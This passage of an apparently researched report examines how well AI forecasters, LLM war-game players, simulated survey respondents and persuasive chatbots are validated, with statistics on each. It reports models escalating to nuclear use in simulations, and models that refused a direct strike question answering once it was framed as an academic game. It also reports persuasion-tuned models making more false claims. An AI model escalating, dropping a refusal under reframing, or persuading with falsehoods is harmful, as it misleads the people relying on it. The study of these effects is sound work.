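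A difference of 0.01 matters in this field, since two models tested a year apart on ForecastBench differed by only 0.015. The professionals and bots at Metaculus share about 99 questions a season, so at three seasons a year it would take more than two and a half years to collect 785 questions. By then developers would have replaced all the systems. Even a single season is slow compared with the pace of development. The spring tournament began in January, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results in September.

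The spring comparison had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. If the true gap was the 1.25 points observed, Metaculus would have needed about 1,650 questions, or nearly seventeen seasons' worth, to detect it reliably. The data still limit how far behind the bots could plausibly have been. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the bots gave the actual outcome about 5 percent less probability than the professionals did. That figure is useful to buyers alongside the significance test because it gives them a reasonable worst case.

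Larger advantages take fewer questions to confirm. In the lowest of Alexander's three estimates, the best possible AI would typically disagree with a 50 percent market price by 14 points. That would improve the Brier score by about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so about 370 independent questions would be enough. The market would have to be evenly divided on every one of them, and such questions are much scarcer than ordinary ones.

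### Questions that share an answer

These numbers assume that each question provides new information. In practice, a war in the Persian Gulf could decide ten questions at once, about oil, petrol, inflation and shipping. A forecaster who expected the war would look brilliant on all ten because of one correct judgment. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the score differences within a group, then

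effective number of questions = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 100 questions provide as much information as 27 independent ones. The ministry would then need about 2,900 questions instead of 785.

Metaculus gives related questions less weight when it ranks the bots, but every question counts equally in the comparison with professionals. If some of those questions were related, the intervals in the table are too narrow. Correlation is also a concern for ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which can appear about ten days after a system enters, once at least 225 dataset questions have answers. Those answers all depend on the same ten days of news. The Institute says its own checks suggest the early rankings are reliable, but it waits 50 days before adding a system to the main ranking.

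### Rare events and distant ones

A good average score is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict rare events. Suppose the true chance that a particular neighbour will invade in a given year is 1 percent. A perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.0099. A useless system that always answers zero would have an expected score of 0.0100, which is almost as good. Metaculus's logarithmic score penalises a forecast of zero much more heavily, but only after an invasion has happened.

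If the true risk of an invasion is 1 percent, a system that forecasts 3 percent could lead a government to spend heavily on defences it doesn't need. Showing that this system is less accurate than one that forecasts 1 percent would take about 780 independent forecasts, only about eight of which would be followed by an invasion. A ministry that made one forecast a year for each of ten borders would need 78 years to collect that many.

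Conditional forecasts have a similar problem, because researchers can score a forecast of what will happen if a party wins only if the party does win. If each condition has a one-in-four chance of being met, they would need about 3,140 questions to get 785 they can score. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions.

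The main difficulty in testing forecasts years ahead is the wait. A test of ten-year forecasts that began in 2026 would produce its result in 2036, when nobody would still be using the system tested. Scoring only the questions settled so far gives the wrong answer. Suppose researchers ask about 100 events, each with a 30 percent chance of happening by 2036. If they check in 2028, they can score only the events that have happened, because the others could still occur. On those questions, an alarmist who answered 90 percent to everything would have a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, and an accurate forecaster who answered 30 percent would have 0.49. Over the full ten years, the alarmist would score about 0.57 and the accurate forecaster 0.21.

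A system with a good record over three months may also do well over five years, but researchers can only assume so, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test it properly. Forecasters can do well on short-term questions by reading the news quickly and expecting little to change, but both help less as the horizon grows. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years.

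A small test of somewhat longer horizons is due in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest that opens early in the year, accepts AI entrants and has about 35 questions, all resolving by the end of December. If score differences again have a standard deviation of 0.1, a contest of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 0.047 Brier points or more, roughly three times the difference between the two ForecastBench models tested a year apart.

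## Simulations: language models in war games and as survey respondents

War games are meant to explore decisions, not to predict results. In a game about a naval blockade of an island, for example, officers playing the blockaded side may discover that they run out of fuel before food, or that the other side mistakes their warning for preparation for an attack. They can then buy fuel or change the warning, so the game is useful even if the blockade never happens.

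A war game between people takes days of senior officers' time, so a military staff may play a scenario only once or twice. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that planners can run far more games with language models as the players. But when the runs share one model, one briefing and one set of rules, they show how much the model's behaviour varies and provide very little evidence about the odds in the real world. If 300 of 500 such simulated blockades end in war, the chance that a real one would do so could still be far from 60 percent.

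### The first experiments

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues simulated a 14-day crisis among eight invented nations, with copies of a single language model leading all eight in each simulation. As Elbaum and Panter describe the design, each nation had its own history and goals. Every simulated day, each copy received a description of the state of the world and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then summarized the consequences, and the next day started from that summary. Rivera and colleagues tested five models with three openings (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

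Every model escalated, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when sudden escalations would occur. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings to give preferred answers, escalated most. The scoring gives rare events great weight. A nuclear strike counts as 60 and a peace initiative as −2, so one strike outweighs 29 peace initiatives. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are also long out of date.

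Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Few later studies have included human players, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the game rewards aggression.

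### A nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three more recent models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model wrote an assessment of both sides, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had chosen it.

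| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The last column also counts the games each model played against itself. At least one side reached this level in 95 percent of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count includes every action higher on the scale, and one of those is only a threat of a strategic strike, so actual use may have been less common. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by raising GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

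GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when the game had no deadline, but it escalated sharply and usually won when there was one. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had based this assessment on GPT-5.2's behaviour earlier in the game, when the deadline was still distant.

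The effect of deadlines is less certain than these results suggest. If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons does little to restrain these models. He suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The game's design is another possible explanation. In some scenarios, the models read that the opportunity might not come again, every game produced a winner, and nobody died. People might also use nuclear weapons freely under those rules, but the study had no human players for comparison. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of Gemini's erratic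 play and its remarks about using unpredictability as a tool.

### What changes the result

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each question offered a fixed list of options. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every version five times with the options in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers.

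In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time. Models appeared much more restrained here than in Payne's tournament, where each game gave them many chances to escalate. A player that makes a nuclear choice on 8 percent of turns will make at least one in about 74 percent of games lasting 16 turns, the tournament average. The two studies also define nuclear choices differently, so they may conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

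The models' answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

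The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the others. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, but that benchmark covered escalation and intervention in general. Some differences between countries may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

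The list of options can also distort the results. When the only options were to cooperate on arms control or refuse, GLM and Gemini refused in about 70 percent of answers, which seems hawkish. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" added, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only the language of the prompt changes. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

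Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They ran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
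| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking rivals | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Its experiment shows that a user can make this model less aggressive without technical skill, but it didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer advice may not have been better. If asking the model to consider peace makes it peaceful, asking it to consider victory may make it aggressive. An official could then get support for almost any policy by adjusting the prompt, perhaps without realizing it.

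### No wars to score against

To test how well a war game predicts real crises, researchers would need records of many crises between great powers, showing what each side knew and did. Such crises are rare, and none between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war. Payne observes that the nuclear taboo may seem stronger than it is, because we can only study crises that ended without nuclear use.

Replaying a historical crisis doesn't solve the problem, because a model asked to play Kennedy in 1962 has read how the Cuban missile crisis ended. This is the same look-ahead bias that inflates backtests on share prices. Inventing the countries hides the outcome, but the model can still draw on ideas about strategy that it has read. Payne's models wrote about credibility, commitment and escalation much as the strategists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn did, and he counts some of this as support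 for their theories. But he also thinks the models' abilities probably come from training on human writing, including the literature on strategy. The resemblance may therefore show only that the models learned the theories, and real leaders may behave differently.

Such repetition can mislead researchers who simulate ordinary people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested models that imitated particular people. One study measured the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option someone has already selected for them. The models showed a strong default effect in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new version, where real people still showed it. The researchers suspect that the models were repeating published results. They found the discrepancy by giving real people the new version. Researchers can't check a simulated nuclear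 crisis this way, because they can't put real presidents through a newly invented one.

Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from experts, which would at least have provided a human baseline. One reason was that experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them.

War games can be useful without validation if planners treat the results as ideas to check. If one run in 500 ends with the blockading side cutting undersea cables, a planner who doesn't know how likely that is can still ask engineers how long repairs would take, and might learn that the island has only one repair ship.

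### Simulated survey averages

Simulated survey respondents are easier to test because researchers can ask real people the same questions. In the simplest method, called silicon sampling, researchers give a language model a description such as "woman, 34, university degree, lives in Ohio" and have it answer a survey as that person might. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated population. Companies already sell these simulated panels, and Peng and colleagues report that one start-up, Simile, recently raised $100 million.

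To compare simulated and real answers, researchers often use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |simulated share − real share|

If real answers split 50, 30 and 20 percent and simulated ones split 56, 27 and 17, the distance is ½ × (6 + 3 + 3), or 6 percentage points. That is the share of simulated people who would have to change their answers for the two results to match.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a specialised system that runs on a laptop. Its results differed from real European opinion surveys by an average of 6.1 points, about the same as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On new questions, the system was off by 4.7 points and the two Claude models by 3.7 and 3.3. On another set of questions, the system was off by 4.5 points, while simply using the national result for every group was off by 5.6. Most of the system's accuracy therefore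 came from roughly matching national opinion, though it also got the direction of differences between groups right about 84 percent of the time.

Results on unfamiliar questions can be much worse. In the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, simulated averages differed from real ones by 0.35 standard deviations, which would be about 18 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. The researchers calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Simulating more people, even 100,000, would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove the error, because they all share the same model's bias.

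### Individuals and digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on detailed information about one real person. Peng and colleagues built theirs by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked the person and the twin the same new questions and calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of possible answers)

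| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75 percent is only 12 points above the 63 percent that random answers score. Correlation measures whether the twins rank people correctly. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based only on demographics might both answer 3, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin's answer is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person scored higher. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins explain only about 4 percent of the differences between people. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

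Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also answered surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It was right 72.8 percent of the time when given both the interviews and the surveys, and 60.4 percent when given only demographics. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 percent of the time.

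Relative accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, can mislead. The combined simulation's is 92 percent (72.8 divided by 79.5), but always giving the most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time, which is already a relative accuracy of 75 percent. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency a simulation closes. The combined simulation closes about two thirds of that gap, and the demographic one about 5 percent.

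The two studies' results probably differ partly because the models had to predict different things. The interviews already contained the answers to about one in ten of the General Social Survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, which is closer to what a company or campaign would want to know. The models and accuracy measures also differed, so the gap between the results doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

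### Too little variety

Simulated people tend to be too similar. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated samples retained only about 24 percent of the real spread of opinion in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. How much of the spread is retained depends on the topic and the model. For attitudes to homosexuality, which the study describes as Singapore's one live moral division, the simulations retained up to 70 percent. Newer models do not always retain more. In Park and colleagues' survey, Opus 5.5, given only demographics, retained 70 percent of the spread, while the older GPT-4o lost very little.

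A simulation can also match the average answer to every question but get wrong how often those answers occur together. Suppose half of a population attends church weekly, half supports legal abortion, and only 10 percent do both. A simulated sample in which 25 percent do both can match the two averages, but it has 2.5 times too many churchgoers who support legal abortion. A campaign that used this sample to plan its messages would waste money by overestimating the size of that group.

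Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem with complete sets of answers to 100 questions. They found the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated person and compared it with the distance to the most similar other real person:

coverage gap = distance to nearest simulated person / distance to nearest other real person

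The measure uses the 95th percentile of each distance, so it focuses on the people whom the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means that the simulated sample is as good as another sample of real people. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an American election survey. A program that drew each answer at random from the real totals, ignoring any connection between questions, scored 1.16 and 1.25. The program had an advantage because it used the real answers and the language models did not. Larger models and longer prompts reduced the gap in some cases, but no language model matched a statistical model that also reproduced how answers to pairs of questions are related.

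### Small groups, wording and elections

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Better information can reduce this problem. With Park and colleagues' richer data, the accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Small groups are still hard to check. If a survey of 1,000 people includes 20 members of a religious minority, the margin of error for that group is about 22 points. A company may want to simulate the group because its members are hard to recruit, but the company then lacks the real answers it needs to test the simulation.

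*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) lists models' sensitivity to the survey's format among the known problems. People are sensitive to format too. For example, they agree with more statements when they must answer yes or no to each than when they tick all that apply. A good simulation should change its answers as people do, so a model whose answers stay the same in every format could also be wrong. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which models' survey answers moved towards random choice when researchers shuffled the answer options.

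In an early simulation of voting, Argyle and colleagues (2023) used language models to reproduce vote choices in American election surveys. This was a backtest, because the elections had already taken place. Current simulations may not be accurate enough to forecast the next election. The smallest distance in the European comparison was 3.3 points. In a two-candidate race, that would shift the gap between the candidates by 6.6 points, enough to predict the wrong winner in many close elections. Errors for different groups may partly cancel out in the national total, but a shared political bias would not. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins did worse on political questions than on most others.

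*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that even when a simulation matches survey answers, this doesn't show that it predicts behaviour, because people often don't do what they say they will. Someone who tells a pollster that they will vote may stay at home, but a simulated voter has no actual turnout to compare with its answer. A proper test would publish simulated results before many elections and compare them with both the polls and the votes.

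### Predicting experiments

Simulations do better at predicting which messages or policies will change people's answers. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people who saw different versions of a text, and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect. An earlier version of the study with slightly different data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could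 not have read, which is strong evidence that the model was not just repeating known results.

A correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If every prediction were five times too large, the correlation would stay the same. In five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the correlation was 0.92, but the typical predicted effect, measured in standard deviations, was 4.9 times too large even with interviews and surveys. Too little variety in the simulated answers contributes to the problem, because dividing by a smaller spread makes the same difference look larger.

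Researchers who used such predictions to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people. Detecting a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 percent power takes about 390 people in each group. If a simulation predicts an effect 4.9 times as large, the same formula gives about 17.

Predictions are also less reliable outside surveys. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports low correlations between predicted and actual results for field experiments, which test people in ordinary life, and for differences in how groups respond. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) did better, predicting the outcomes of 276 published economics field experiments with 78 percent accuracy. Their system was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, and its training data may have included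 some of the results.

Realistic answers are a poor guide to whether a simulation will predict effects correctly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) tested three models against an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The resemblance between simulated and real answers was only weakly related to how accurately the models predicted the effects. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predictions worse, and the mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes. Two more international experiments showed the same pattern. This is a reason for caution in war games, where planners usually have little except apparent realism to judge a simulation by.

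### Correcting the errors

Researchers can use people's real answers to correct a simulation as well as criticise it. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. On studies outside its training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better than the original model's did. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers. It reached 75.2 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, higher than Opus 5.5, and reduced most of the distortions further.

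Another method keeps the simulation but uses a sample of real people to correct it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several versions. The basic one is

estimate = average simulated answer + average (real answer − simulated answer)

The second average uses only people who have both a real answer and a simulated one. If the simulated average for the whole population is 60, and real answers in the sample are on average 8 points below their simulated versions, the corrected estimate is 52. The correction removes the model's bias, but how much money it saves depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between people. With the best weighting and unlimited free simulations, the number of real people needed falls by a proportion equal to the square of the correlation between real and simulated answers. At Peng and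 colleagues' correlation of 0.20, a study that needed 1,000 people would still need 960. At 0.64, which Park and colleagues achieved on questions with ordered answers, it would need about 590.

Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. These games are much simpler than a war but also involve cooperation, trust and self-interest. Opus 5.5 played too rationally, earning more than people would, and adding interviews and surveys did not fix this. Its predictions were no closer to people's choices than guesses of the average for each game. The specially trained model made smaller errors, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer and was too generous instead.

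The researchers knew what each participant had done, so they could see that their correction had replaced one mistake with another. Elbaum and Panter's instructions also made their simulated governments more peaceful, but nobody can tell whether this made the simulation more accurate, because nobody knows what real governments would have done in the same crisis.

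## Controlled experiments: how far a conversation with AI moves opinion

Persuasion is easier to test than war games because researchers can measure how a chatbot changes real people's opinions. In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "rents should be capped", from 0 to 100. They then talk to a randomly assigned chatbot, instructed either to argue for the statement or to chat about something neutral, and rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average change in ratings after the persuasive chat minus the average change after the neutral one. The neutral chat shows how much ratings change simply because people answer the same question twice. Some studies leave it out and report only the change in ratings after the persuasive chat, which is a less reliable measure of persuasion.

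### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants had to send only two messages to earn their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Conversation worked better than a written message. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41 percent) further by chatting than with a 200-word text it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52 percent) further. Static messages have some effect too, as Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were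 clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

To test the effect of size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave open models of many sizes the same training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the compute used to build a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. Among commercial models, which differ in their post-training (further training after a model has learned from a mass of text), they found no reliable link between size and persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2-point gain that the researchers' curve for all the models predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

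They also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for the commercial models. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore match much of a larger rival's persuasive power if it could collect enough conversations to train on.

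Telling the model about a participant's views, or training it on such details, added only 0.4 points to its effect on average and never more than 1. Instructions mattered more, with a model told to use facts and evidence moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's own moral values and asking sympathetic questions, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

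The researchers estimate that a developer could combine the most effective features into a chatbot that moves opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who start out opposed.

### Voters and candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random, and then said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

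| Election | Candidate | Extra support among people whose chatbot argued for the candidate rather than the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These figures are percentages of people, not points on an opinion scale. They overstate the effect of a single persuader, because the comparison group was being pushed the other way. Among Canadians who heard the case for Carney, for example, his support was 5.0 points higher after the conversation than before it. The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, but the experiment didn't test this.

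The chatbots also affected how likely Americans said they were to vote. Trump supporters who heard the case for Trump put their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who heard the case for Harris, and Harris supporters showed nearly the same pattern. The change came mostly from people who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada, supporters of the two candidates showed no significant overall increase.

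*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reported that older chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos, both immediately and five weeks later. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. Their chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 points, although the researchers took the video figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The videos lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns, so some of the chatbots' lead may come from the extra time people spent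 with them.

### Against expert persuaders

A fairer comparison puts human persuaders in the same kind of conversation as the AI and gives them a strong reason to succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people being persuaded chatted by text about British policy with either an AI model or a human, without being told which.

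| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | About 13 conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
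| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, earned a bonus for every persuasive conversation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

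To coach the debaters, the researchers built a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. The gap between debaters and AI, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. But the debaters' own improvement was 1.0 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

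Limiting the AI's message length and speed closed the gap. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers made one version of the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

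This makes the result hard to apply outside text chat. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far fewer than people speak, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. In a spoken debate they could deliver several times as much material, so much of the AI's advantage might disappear, though it would remain in text messaging. The researchers acknowledge that voice, video and face-to-face conversation may give different results.

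### Many claims, true or false

Both groups of researchers attribute the AI's success to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims it makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims, while the slow, brief version made about 12. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

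The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so something else about the debaters' messages must have made up the difference. The researchers also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so they can't separate the effect of fewer claims from that of a slower conversation on the AI's lost persuasiveness.

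Experiments that take facts away give more direct evidence of their effect. When Lin and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for Poilievre without facts or evidence, it raised his support by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a chatbot was much less effective at weakening belief in conspiracy theories when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Writing about half as much as usual made little difference. A moderate number of relevant facts may therefore be enough to persuade people on some topics.

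Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information instruction as the 2025 study. The instruction slightly increased the effect of three models but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

Models that make more claims often make more false ones. In the 2025 study, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds, because a model told to use fabricated information made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

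In the 2026 experiments, where nobody else could point out errors during the conversation, inaccurate claims went with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants whose partner made many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied, with a correlation of 0.05.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with an AI about something unrelated. They could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude raised both the share of people who donated and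 the amount that donors gave. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is still a smaller sacrifice than the £20 test that Narayanan and Kapoor consider insufficient.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used instructions designed to produce action.

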